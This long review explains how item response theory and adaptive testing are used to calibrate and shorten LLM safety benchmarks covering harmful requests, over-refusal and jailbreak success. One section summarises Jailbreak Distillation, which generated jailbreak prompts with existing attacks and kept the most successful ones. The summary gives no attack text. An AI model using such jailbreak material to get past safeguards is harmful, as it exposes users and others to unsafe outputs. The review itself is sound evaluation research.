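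*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared three responses per prompt with 100, using about 90 safety prompts and four models at temperature 0. All four models had fewer failure-free prompts with 100 responses, as expected when a model has more chances to fail. The estimated failure rates also took about 20 to 50 responses per prompt to settle, which is roughly what sampling theory predicts. For a prompt that a model passes half the time, the estimated pass rate has a standard error of 29 percentage points with three responses and 8 points with 40.

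Repeating a prompt is most useful for checking the curve. Suppose the curve predicts a 50% chance that a model will respond safely to a prompt, but the true chance is 80%. A single response can't reveal the error, because both outcomes are equally likely under the curve. Forty responses would include about 32 safe ones instead of the predicted 20, a gap of nearly four standard errors.

More responses from the same models are a poor substitute for more models. Let M be the number of models and N the number of responses from each. Let τ² be the variance of the models' true pass rates around the curve's predictions, and v the variance of a single response around a model's own rate. The variance of the panel's average pass rate on one prompt is then

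(τ² + v/N) / M.

Increasing N reduces only the second term, but increasing M reduces both. Suppose the curve predicts 50% for every model, and the true rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 360 responses in total, the standard error is 7.1 points for nine models with 40 responses each, 3.2 for 90 models with four each, and 2.6 for 360 models with one each.

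Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the scatter between models is large. They fitted their curves without a tenth of the model-prompt pairs, then used the curves to predict the pass rates for those pairs. For harmful requests, the typical error (root mean square) was about 25 percentage points. Random variation in 40 responses accounts for at most about a tenth of the squared error. The rest comes from prompts that are unusually easy or hard for particular models, and from errors in the fitted abilities and difficulties. Collecting 400 responses instead of 40 would do little to reduce either of these.

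An evaluator who can add models should therefore usually do so before collecting repeated responses. Repeated responses are useful when few suitable models exist, or when a sample of prompts needs a closer check against the curve.

### One parameter or two

The two teams disagree about whether each prompt should have its own discrimination parameter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include one because discrimination varied widely within their benchmarks and they use those differences to choose informative prompts.

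Wang and colleagues leave out the discrimination parameter, partly because of a property that Rasch called specific objectivity. In the one-parameter model, the gap in difficulty between two prompts is the same for every language model. Any suitable panel of language models should therefore give the same difficulty estimates, apart from a shift of the whole scale. The two-parameter model lacks this property because curves with different slopes cross. A prompt with a steeper curve can be harder than another prompt for a weak language model and easier for a strong one.

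Their other reason is accuracy on the hidden pairs, which they measured with a prediction loss (lower is better). For over-refusal, the loss was 6,191 with one parameter and 6,913 with two. For harmful requests, the losses were much closer, at 7,231 and 7,284. The one-parameter model also had a lower loss in the other two categories. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a single random choice of hidden pairs, and it tests predictions only for models already in the panel.

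Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose two parameters although BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters, mostly favoured one. Wang and colleagues chose one although BIC favoured two over one in all four categories. The number of responses per model-prompt pair helps explain why BIC's preference differed between the studies. When a model has an unusual pass rate on a prompt, 40 responses make that rate look like strong evidence for an extra parameter, even though it comes from one model and may not recur in others.

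The three-parameter model, which includes a minimum pass rate, predicted the hidden pairs best for harmful requests, with a loss of 6,843, but not for any other category. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw signs of such a minimum only on HarmBench, which supplied 200 of the 875 plain requests behind Wang and colleagues' harmful prompts. This adds a little to the evidence for judge leniency, but a panel of nine is too small to settle the matter.

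### Why small panels exaggerate discrimination

A small panel can make an ordinary prompt look extremely sharp. If every model above some level of ability passes a prompt and every model below it fails, the curve fits better the steeper it gets, so the estimate of the discrimination a has no upper limit. With few models, this perfect split can easily happen by chance. For example, if five models with abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 each respond once to a prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a true discrimination of 1, the chance of a perfect split is 57%. With nine models spread evenly over the same range, it is still 20%.

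Selection makes the problem worse, because an evaluator who picks the prompts with the highest estimated discrimination will pick many whose estimates are high by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by randomly dividing their models into two halves and fitting the curves separately in each. They took the 25 prompts with the highest estimated discrimination in one half and checked their estimates in the other. On average over ten divisions, the prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Each half had up to 96 models, so even a panel of that size is small for selecting prompts by discrimination.

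The researchers reduced the exaggeration with regularising priors, assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards more typical values unless the data strongly support them. They put a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the curve's intercept. The 25 sharpest prompts then kept 68% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, while most other estimates hardly changed.

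Information depends on the square of discrimination, so overestimating discrimination overstates information by a larger factor. If every selected prompt's true discrimination were 28% of its estimate, the evaluator would overstate the information at the threshold about thirteenfold. At 68%, the factor would be about two. A standard error calculated from the estimated curves of selected prompts is therefore too small, even with good priors.

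Repeated responses do not solve this. Wang and colleagues limited how steep their two-parameter curves could become, and many prompts still hit that limit with 40 responses per pair. Leaving discrimination out is safer with nine models, while estimating it with priors is reasonable with well over a hundred. For panels in between, an evaluator could hold out whole models from the fit and check which version better predicts the held-out models' responses.

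### Whether the difficulties hold up

Wang and colleagues tested their calibration by removing each of the nine models in turn and fitting the curves again.

| | Harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rank correlation with the original difficulties | 0.992 | 0.978 |
| Median change in difficulty (logits) | 0.115 | 0.080 |
| Change exceeded by 5% of difficulty estimates (logits) | 0.438 | 0.343 |
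| Largest change in a removed model's estimated ability (logits) | 0.034 | 0.030 |

Changes of this size hardly matter for choosing prompts. A prompt placed 0.44 logits from a model's threshold by mistake still gives about 95% of the maximum information when a is 1. A few prompts were much less stable, and in every category at least one moved by more than ten logits. Evaluators should check prompts individually for such large shifts, since the rank correlation can be high even when a few prompts move this much.

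The changes were also larger than chance would produce if the one-parameter model were correct. In data simulated from that model, the median change was 0.035 logits for harmful requests and 0.032 for over-refusal, so the real changes were about 3.3 and 2.5 times as large. Specific objectivity therefore holds only approximately for these prompts. The test is also mild, because each new fit still used eight of the nine original models, and the researchers had selected the prompts using all nine. It does not show what would happen with an entirely different panel.

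A common check of individual prompts compares the size of the prediction errors with the size expected from the curve. It is a less strict test than predicting hidden responses. Every harmful request that Wang and colleagues kept passed the check, although the curves' predictions for hidden pairs were typically off by 25 points. They had rescaled the check so that the usual limits for single responses would apply, which removed the extra sensitivity that 40 responses provide.

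### One scale or several

A single calibration assumes that one kind of ability explains the responses to all the prompts. To test this across benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 models separately on each of their eight and looked for shared patterns with factor analysis. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

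- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones, lies at the opposite end.
- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a set of health-related prompts.

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Averaging the two kinds of score would therefore cancel out much of what each measures. Reversing the over-refusal score before averaging would avoid this, but the result would measure only how strict a model is.

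The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but the third is less certain because some of the researchers' statistical criteria favoured three factors and others two. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which group together, are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, in which a program looks for set phrases in the response. Their shared factor may therefore partly reflect how models word their refusals rather than what the prompts contain. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help to settle this. The researchers describe the factor names as summaries of the patterns, not as established traits.

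A small panel of models would be a poor basis for such conclusions. Among Wang and colleagues' nine models, Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest ability on harmful requests and the lowest on over-refusal. The correlation between the two abilities is about −0.56 across all nine models, but about +0.31 without Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers calibrated the categories separately from the start, so their results do not depend on this correlation.

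Harmful and harmless requests therefore need separate calibrations, and an evaluator should report a model's position on each. Misuse-capability questions need a third calibration, because a model can know a lot about a dangerous subject and still refuse to discuss it. Harmful requests may themselves need more than one scale. Wang and colleagues excluded HarmBench's copyright prompts because they thought those prompts tested something else, and the instability of copyright requests in Larsen's data supports that decision.

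Prompts also need to be recalibrated when the judge changes, because their measured difficulty depends on the scoring rule. Broadwater compared Gemma 3N E4B with GPT-OSS-20B under three definitions of failure. Gemma's failure rate was 4.25 times GPT-OSS-20B's when only harmful responses counted, 11.37 times when other non-refusals counted too, and 2.49 times when gibberish was added.

The panel should also run at the same temperature as the models under test. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate under the broadest definition fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. The other three models' rates changed little, so no single correction for temperature would fit all four.

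### Looking for borderline prompts inside a model

In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduce RASS, a method for finding borderline over-refusal prompts without calibrating each one on a panel. RASS uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt as the model processes it.

The researchers had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless prompts that still sounded suspicious. They then chose 120 over-refusal anchor prompts per language, all of which several models refused, and a set of harmful anchors. They calculated the average direction from the harmful anchors to the over-refusal anchors in the hidden states of the model under study. They scored each candidate prompt by how closely its shift from the harmful original to the rewritten version followed that direction. The highest-scoring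 prompts for several models together formed MORBench, a set of 8,400 prompts in seven languages.

Scoring a candidate takes one pass through the model, with no response to generate or judge. Results on the English prompts varied by model. LLaMA2-7B refused 6.0% of the unselected prompts and 61.3% of those in MORBench. Refusal rates for the two larger LLaMA2 models rose from about 6% to 33% and 36%. DeepSeek-R1-8B's rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%, and none of the other four models refused more than 9% of the selected prompts. If each rate is the chance of refusal on a typical prompt, selection raised the information per prompt about fourfold for LLaMA2-7B but only by about a quarter for DeepSeek-R1-8B. The method also worked less well outside English. LLaMA2-7B refused 16% of the Japanese prompts in MORBench, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian.

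RASS requires access to a model's hidden states, which outside evaluators do not have for most proprietary models. It also assumes that a straight line through those states can capture the difference between harmful requests and over-refusal prompts. A panel needs neither the access nor the assumption, because it uses only model responses. RASS still depends on other models, since its anchors come from prompts that several of them refuse.

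Its scores also mean something different from difficulty estimates. A higher score is supposed to indicate a greater chance of refusal, so picking the highest scores is a way to find prompts the model refuses rather than ones it refuses half the time. The scores are specific to each model, so they can't be used to compare models on a common scale. An evaluator with access to hidden states could still use them to narrow a large pool of candidates before collecting a panel's responses.

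## Choosing the prompts: fixed sets and adaptive tests

After calibrating a bank of prompts, an evaluator must choose which ones to give a new model. A fixed set contains the same prompts for every model, while an adaptive test selects each prompt based on the model's responses so far. A random sample doesn't use the calibration, so it is the natural baseline for the other two.

Researchers first shortened capability benchmarks, mainly to save money. *Anchor Points* (2023) grouped questions by how closely models' answers to them agreed, and kept one question from each group. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues found that 100 chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of about 14,000 questions. A similar project, metabench, followed. Like tinyBenchmarks, it used item response theory to cut benchmarks to between 1%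 and 3% of their length. All three projects produced fixed sets of questions. Hofmann and colleagues introduced an adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, in 2025, and two teams applied adaptive testing to safety benchmarks in 2026.

### Rules for building a fixed set

The simplest rules only remove prompts. Wang and colleagues' filter requires at least one panel model to respond safely to a prompt 20% to 80% of the time. They preferred it to a rule based on the panel's average, which can look usable even when no model is near its threshold. For example, if eight of nine models always respond safely to a prompt and the ninth never does, the average is 89%.

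That filter needs repeated responses from each model. Spagliardi and colleagues, who had one response per model, dropped items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. With panels of their size, this removes only the items on which all the models agreed.

Filtering usually leaves far more prompts than a short test needs. To choose among them, Spagliardi and colleagues tried three rules based on item information, I = a²P(1 − P), calculated at the estimated ability of each panel model:

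1. Total information. For each prompt, add up the information it gives about every panel model. Rank the prompts by this total and take as many as needed from the top.
2. Greedy selection. For each unused prompt, calculate what every panel model's standard error would be if the set included that prompt, and add up these errors. Put the prompt with the lowest sum into the set, then repeat.
3. Greedy selection within difficulty quartiles. Divide the prompts into four equal groups by difficulty. Take the groups in turn, each time adding the prompt from that group that lowers the summed standard errors the most.

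Ranking prompts by total information can leave a minority of models poorly measured. Suppose a panel has eight models with an ability of 0 and two with an ability of 3, and the bank has plenty of prompts at both difficulties, all with a = 1. A prompt at difficulty 0 has total information of 2.09 and a prompt at difficulty 3 has 0.86, so the top ten prompts are all at difficulty 0. With those ten prompts, the standard error is 0.63 for the eight weaker models but 1.49 for the two stronger ones.

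Greedy selection also begins with two prompts at difficulty 0. After that, another prompt at difficulty 0 would help less than one at difficulty 3, because the standard error falls more slowly as information accumulates. The final greedy set has eight prompts at difficulty 0 and two at difficulty 3. Its standard errors are 0.69 for the weaker models, which is slightly less precise, and 1.08 for the stronger ones, which is much more precise.

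The quartile rule spreads prompts across the difficulty scale, even where the panel has few models. This helps if a new model's ability is unusual for the panel, but it uses prompts on parts of the scale where there may be no model to test.

Spagliardi and colleagues also adapted two rules that do not use item response theory. One is a simplified version of Anchor Points. The other, based on the DISCO method, ranks prompts by how evenly the panel splits between safe and unsafe responses. This ranking favors prompts of medium difficulty but does not measure discrimination, so a prompt that splits the panel at random can rank as high as one that separates safer models from less safe ones.

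### Choosing prompts because they succeed

An evaluator who wants to expose failures might choose the prompts that cause the most failures. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built benchmarks this way in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They ran existing attacks on four small open models to turn 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into a large pool of candidate prompts. They then scored each candidate by how many models it succeeded against and kept the top 500. A prompt that succeeds against all four models gets the highest score, but a researcher running a calibration study on the same models would discard it because all four respond to it in the same way.

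The researchers tested the result on ten other models, which form 45 pairs. They counted a pair as separated if the 95% confidence intervals for the two attack success rates did not overlap. The table shows their results for single-turn prompts.

| How they chose the 500 prompts | Average attack success rate | Pairs separated | Original requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
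| Most successful overall | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| Most successful for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| Best one for each request, then most successful overall | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

Choosing the most successful prompts raised the average success rate by nearly 29 percentage points but separated seven fewer pairs of models than random choice did. Zhang and colleagues explain that the differences between models shrink when most prompts succeed against most models. This floor effect appears in the benchmark of most successful prompts, where the attack success rate was 93.8% for one of the larger models and 97.4% for another. A typical prompt with a success rate of 97.4% gives about a tenth as much information as one with a success rate of 50%. The random sample did well partly by luck, because the pool's average success rate happened to be close to 50%.

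Selecting prompts by success sometimes also separated more pairs of models. Among prompts with several turns, random choice separated 31 pairs, while taking the best prompt for each request and then the most successful overall separated 36, with a much higher success rate. With only ten models, a difference of a few pairs is weak evidence. But selection by success does not stop at a 50% success rate, and adding stronger attacks to the pool would push the scores closer to the floor. The method is better suited to showing that models have weaknesses than to comparing them.

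### How an adaptive test works

An adaptive test repeats a short loop:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the average that the prior assumes.
2. Calculate the information that each unused prompt would give at the current estimate, and pick the highest.
3. Give the prompt to the model and have the judge score the response.
4. Estimate the model's ability again from all its responses so far.
5. Stop if the test has reached its maximum length or the standard error is small enough. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

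If all prompts have the same discrimination, step 2 always picks the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.

We can work through the first two rounds by hand. Suppose a is 1 for every prompt and the prior is the one Spagliardi and colleagues used, so the estimate again satisfies θ = Σ a(x − P). Here x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The prior adds one unit of information, so the standard error is 1 / √(1 + ΣI).

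The first prompt has a difficulty of 0, and the model responds safely. The equation becomes

θ = 1 − σ(θ),

which gives 0.40. The test therefore moves to a prompt with a difficulty of 0.40, and this time the model responds unsafely. The equation now has a term for each response:

θ = [1 − σ(θ)] + [0 − σ(θ − 0.40)].

The solution is about 0.07, so the next prompt would have a difficulty close to that.

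| Round | Difficulty of prompt | Response | Ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Safe | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | Unsafe | 0.07 | 0.82 |

Two responses have barely reduced the uncertainty. If every prompt were perfectly matched to the model, the standard error after *n* prompts would be 1 / √(1 + na²/4). With a = 1, this is 0.53 after ten prompts and 0.30 after forty. With a = 2, it is 0.30 after ten. Very short adaptive tests therefore need sharp prompts (those with high *a*) that also match the model in difficulty.

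Early in a test, the estimate may be too far off for a sharp prompt to be useful, so the prompt that is most informative at the current estimate is not always the best choice. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) provides theoretical support for an alternative called a-stratified selection, which starts with less sharp prompts and saves the sharpest until the estimate has settled. This method also keeps the same few prompts from appearing in every test.

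Evaluators can stop an adaptive test after a set number of prompts, but models differ in how many they need for a precise estimate. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping when the standard error fell below the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model tested at different stages of its training, this took around 20 questions at the start and over 80 midway through. *BayesAME* (2026) addresses the case where evaluators want a reliable estimate of the full benchmark score but do not know beforehand how many items that will take. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model is above or below a pass mark can use a different stopping rule.

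An adaptive test can give nearly the same estimate as the whole bank if the bank has enough prompts near the model's threshold. Wang and colleagues checked this with five models from families outside their panel. When a model's ability was within the panel's range, the two estimates differed by an average of 0.13 logits for harmful requests and 0.18 for over-refusal. A difference of 0.13 logits changes the chance of a safe response by about three percentage points at most. But three of the five models were above the panel's range for harmful requests, and their estimates differed by an average of 0.74 logits. For Falcon-H1R-7B, the most extreme, the adaptive estimate was 4.91 and the whole-bank estimate was 3.60. No selection rule can fix this when the bank has few prompts near a model's threshold, so Wang and colleagues generate new prompts for such models.

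### How well short tests reproduce full safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of selection rules on safety benchmarks. For each of six benchmarks, they set aside ten models at random and used the rest to calibrate the items and build the fixed sets. They then ranked the ten models with each short test and compared that ranking with the one from raw scores on the full benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. They repeated this for 70 to 100 splits and averaged the results.

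The table shows the rank correlations at the smallest test size where the adaptive test reached 0.90, among the sizes the researchers tried. The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, where they stopped increasing the size at about 3,000 items.

| Benchmark | Models | All items | Items in short test | Adaptive | Greedy | Greedy within quartiles | Total information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
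| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

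On AIR-Bench 2024, a set of adversarial prompts covering 314 categories of risk, six adaptively chosen items ranked the ten models about as well as the full 5,694, a reduction of 99.9%. The greedy fixed set needed about 11 items to reach the same correlation. The listing for Spagliardi and colleagues' study at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives reductions of 99.7% and 99.0%, or about 17 and 57 items, so the exact minimum evidently depends on the details of the analysis. On the Anthropic Red Team set, SimpleSafetyTests and the biology part of WMDP, the adaptive test used between 80% and 95% fewer items.

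A rank correlation of 0.91 among ten models is still fairly rough. If the first and second models swapped places, the third and fourth did too, and so on down the list, the correlation would be 0.94. The ten models also varied widely in safety, which made them easier to rank. Six prompts may be enough to tell a very safe model from a very unsafe one, but they could not show whether a company's new model is slightly safer than its last.

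The fixed sets did nearly as well as the adaptive test in most cases when the selection rule accounted for the prompts already chosen. Ranking by total information ignores those prompts, and its correlation on the Anthropic Red Team set was only 0.68, worse than random choice. The two rules that do not use item response theory were less consistent. The DISCO-based rule matched the adaptive test on the Anthropic Red Team set, with a correlation of 0.91, but reached only 0.81 on WMDP. Anchor Points did best of any method on HarmBench, at 0.94, but fell to 0.77 on the Anthropic Red Team set.

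Careful selection did not help on two of the benchmarks. On HarmBench, random choice did as well as every other method except Anchor Points. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the methods based on item response theory did better at first, with a correlation of about 0.71 from 19 items, compared with 0.46 for random choice. But the adaptive test was still at 0.70 with 68 items and reached only 0.82 with 3,000, while random choice passed 0.90 with about 556.

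The small calibration panel is a likely reason for the SafetyBench result. With ten models set aside, only 19 were left to calibrate 11,435 items, so many of the items that looked sharpest probably did so by chance. WMDP had the same number of models but about a ninth as many items, and adaptive selection worked better there. At 68 items on SafetyBench, greedy selection within quartiles reached a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for plain greedy selection, so too narrow a range of difficulty may also be part of the problem. The researchers did not test either explanation.

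The spread of discrimination within a benchmark is at best a rough guide to where adaptive selection will help. The spread was smallest in SimpleSafetyTests, yet adaptive selection had a clear advantage there. It was large in SafetyBench, where random selection did better at all but small sizes.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to predict a model's score on the full benchmark, which is harder than predicting only its rank. They calibrated on three-quarters of their models and tested on the rest, over 20 random splits. They also made the comparison with random selection fairer by giving the random sets the same number of items from each benchmark and the same statistical correction for predicting the full score.

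With about ten items, adaptive selection predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. The rank correlations were 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

Spagliardi and colleagues found no advantage from adaptive selection on HarmBench, which seems to conflict with the results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. But the first study assessed rankings of ten models and the second assessed errors in the predicted score, and a method could improve one without improving the other. The studies also used different panels, judges and sets of HarmBench items.

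Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three abilities they had identified. These tests had 24% less error than random items for refusal strictness and 15% less for truthfulness, but only 3% less for contextual harm. For a combined score across all eight benchmarks, adaptive selection kept its advantage over random selection for longer. Its error was 22% lower with 25 items, and random selection needed about 55 items to catch up.

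Defining the combined score properly mattered more than choosing the items well. When the researchers reversed the score for OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test, before averaging, the rank correlation from 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82. None of the selection methods they tried raised the correlation for the original average by that much.

### Why random samples catch up

This is partly because a bank runs out of highly discriminating prompts. Suppose a bank has 1,000 prompts, all at the model's threshold, and 20 have a discrimination of 2 while the rest have 0.5. Each of those 20 gives 16 times as much information as any of the others.

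| Prompts used | Standard error, best prompts first | Standard error, random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The selected test gets most of its precision from the first 20 prompts, and the next 80 add little. The random sample keeps improving and also picks up more of the sharp prompts by chance. Spagliardi and colleagues use this to explain why random selection caught up at around 50 items on AIR-Bench.

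In this example the selected test stays ahead until the bank is exhausted, but in both studies random tests sometimes overtook selected ones. One likely cause is that calibration overestimates the discrimination of the prompts that look sharpest, which makes the selected test less precise than calculated. The target also favours random selection, because both studies measured how well a short test reproduced the result of the full benchmark, including its easy and hard prompts. A random sample is representative of the full benchmark, and its error keeps shrinking as it grows. Because a selected set is unrepresentative, estimating the full result from it depends on the fitted curves, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't correct errors in those curves.

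*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports that, on several benchmarks, one of its methods chose mostly questions of medium difficulty. Random sampling, Anchor Points and a method based on item response theory all produced a mix of difficulties closer to that of the full benchmark.

Prompt selection looks better when it is used to predict something other than the full score. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a model's result on one capability benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. The table shows the average error in predicted rank.

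| Questions per benchmark | Random, raw score | Random, ability estimate | Adaptive, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Random selection never did better than adaptive selection here, but by 500 questions the two performed almost equally if both used ability estimates. At every size, replacing the raw score with an ability estimate improved results more than choosing the questions adaptively did. Spagliardi and colleagues found no such benefit from ability estimates when the items were random, as might be expected when the target is itself a ranking by raw score.

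### Covering every type of harm

The most informative prompts may all concern the same few subjects. In Jailbreak Distillation, choosing the most successful prompts left out 45 of the 200 original requests entirely. A model could do badly on any of those requests without its score changing. Selecting prompts by information carries the same risk, because none of the formulas includes a prompt's subject.

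Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter in an online textbook on measuring AI systems, recommends writing a test specification before choosing any prompts. For red-teaming, which means probing a system for failures, the specification has four parts:

- a list of the types of attack or harm to test
- a minimum number of items for each type
- a target range of difficulty within each type
- a rubric for deciding what counts as a failure

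The chapter describes a trade-off between coverage and depth. Fifty testers who spend an hour each will try many kinds of attack, while five experts who spend ten hours each on one kind will produce harder prompts. An evaluator can combine both groups' prompts in a calibrated bank, then draw evenly across categories for a broad screening or take difficult prompts from one category to examine a known weakness.

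Educational testers call the selection step content balancing and do it in several ways. *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024), a study of a physics test, fixes each topic's share of the questions in advance. After the first question, the program chooses a topic according to those shares, then a question within that topic.

*Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) constrains the selection less. Its program chooses questions purely by information until the number of questions left equals the number of topics not yet covered. From then on, every question has to cover at least one of the remaining topics. A safety evaluator with ten types of harm and a budget of 40 prompts could choose at least the first 30 purely by information.

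The same few sharp items can also appear in almost every test, which lets students memorise them. *Chained computerized adaptive testing* also limits how often each question appears. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) combines this with content balancing by drawing a new random pool for each test. If each pool needs ten fraud prompts and no prompt should appear in more than a quarter of tests, the bank needs at least 40 fraud prompts. Similarly, prompts used heavily to test AI models may end up in training data.

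Balancing reduces precision somewhat whenever it replaces the most informative prompt with a less informative one. In Jailbreak Distillation, choosing the best prompts for each request in turn lowered the average success rate from 81.8% to 73.3%, but it covered every request and separated six more pairs of models. Requiring a few prompts per category doesn't produce a usable score for each category, though. Even if three prompts with a = 1 are exactly at a model's threshold, those three alone give a standard error of 1.15 logits. An evaluator who wants to report on each type of harm needs a separate short test for each.

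People also need to read the selected prompts, because measuring discrimination does not necessarily expose labelling mistakes. The Stanford chapter cites a test set that labelled a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. If strict models refuse this request and lenient ones answer it, the prompt may look informative even though refusing it does not make a model safer.

### When to use each method

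Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive testing when efficiency and an accurate ranking matter most, and fixed sets when simplicity and comparability matter most. A fixed set is easier to run because an evaluator can send all the prompts at once instead of waiting for a verdict on each response. It also gives every model the same prompts, which makes direct comparison easier. Fixed sets were only slightly less accurate in their study, usually lowering rank correlation by no more than 0.05 with the better of the two greedy rules. Adaptive testing is more useful when models differ greatly in ability or when each response is expensive to collect or judge.

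Adaptive tests may also avoid faulty questions. Hofmann and colleagues found that 100-question tests drawn from MMLU contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions with random selection and 0.01 with adaptive selection.

Both adaptive tests and selected fixed sets need a calibrated bank, and building one can take more responses than it saves. The AIR-Bench calibration used about 467,000 responses from 82 models. A six-item test saves 5,688 responses for each new model, so an evaluator starting from nothing would have to test about 82 more models to save as many responses as the calibration used. Spagliardi and colleagues avoided most of this data collection by using published results for four of their six benchmarks. For a one-off evaluation or a short benchmark, they advise running every item.

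A random sample is better when no calibration exists, when the panel is small compared with the bank, or when the evaluator can run more than about 50 to 100 prompts and mainly wants the full benchmark score. It is also safer for a model unlike those in the panel. *Anchor Points* predicted most models' answers well from a few questions but did poorly on outliers. It recommends calibrating on a diverse set of models.

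Random samples can also be balanced and corrected. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of audio models, samples items so that each one is equally likely to come from any task. It then uses models with known full scores to fit a regression that predicts the full score from results on the sampled items. The method requires results from earlier models, but no estimates of item difficulty or discrimination.

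Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests throughout a model's development, for example to compare training methods or check the effect of a new system prompt. A developer may test dozens of versions of one model this way, which spreads the work of calibration over many tests and gives the developer a chance to catch a mistaken result at the next stage.

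## Testing whether a model meets a pass mark

An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model passes can often stop much sooner than one who wants a precise estimate of ability, because if the model is clearly safer than the pass mark requires, it doesn't matter by how much. Psychometricians call this classification testing, and licensing exams are a familiar example. *The sequential probability ratio test in educational testing* (2008) traces one common method back to 1969, when Richard Ferguson used it to decide whether students had mastered a subject.

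### Placing prompts at the pass mark

To decide whether a model passes, an evaluator needs prompts that separate models just above the pass mark from models just below it. These are the prompts with the most item information at the pass mark, whatever the tested model's own level. A model at the pass mark handles them safely about half the time, unless guessing plays a part. The evaluator can choose the prompts in advance and give them to every model in the same order. The responses affect only the length of the test, so Thompson (2007), in *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing*, doesn't count this as adaptive testing.

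The alternative is to choose prompts near the model's own estimated threshold, as an ordinary adaptive test does. Judith Spray and Mark Reckase found in 1994 that selecting at the pass mark was more efficient. In *Item Selection in Adaptive Testing with the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Eggen (1998) compared the two methods by simulating 5,000 people taking a mathematics test from a bank of 250 questions, and found almost no difference.

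| Error rate allowed | Selecting at current estimate: average questions | Correct verdicts | Selecting at pass mark: average questions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.0 | 95.6% | 16.3 | 94.7% |
| 7.5% | 14.9 | 95.0% | 14.0 | 95.2% |
| 10% | 13.2 | 94.9% | 12.7 | 94.8% |

The results are so close because a prompt at the pass mark and a prompt at the tested model's own threshold provide about the same evidence. The evidence from a prompt depends roughly on the gap between the tested model's chance of a safe response and a borderline model's chance. Suppose the tested model is three logits above the pass mark and every prompt has a discrimination of 1. On a prompt at the pass mark, the tested model has a 95% chance of a safe response and the borderline model has a 50% chance. On a prompt at the tested model's threshold, the chances are 50% and 5%, so the gap is the same.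 A prompt halfway between would provide more evidence than either, with chances of 82% and 18%.

In *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test and Binary Item Response Models*, Nydick (2014) calls the usual advice to select items at the pass mark "a bit too simplistic". A rule that also used the current ability estimate made tests noticeably shorter with no loss of accuracy.

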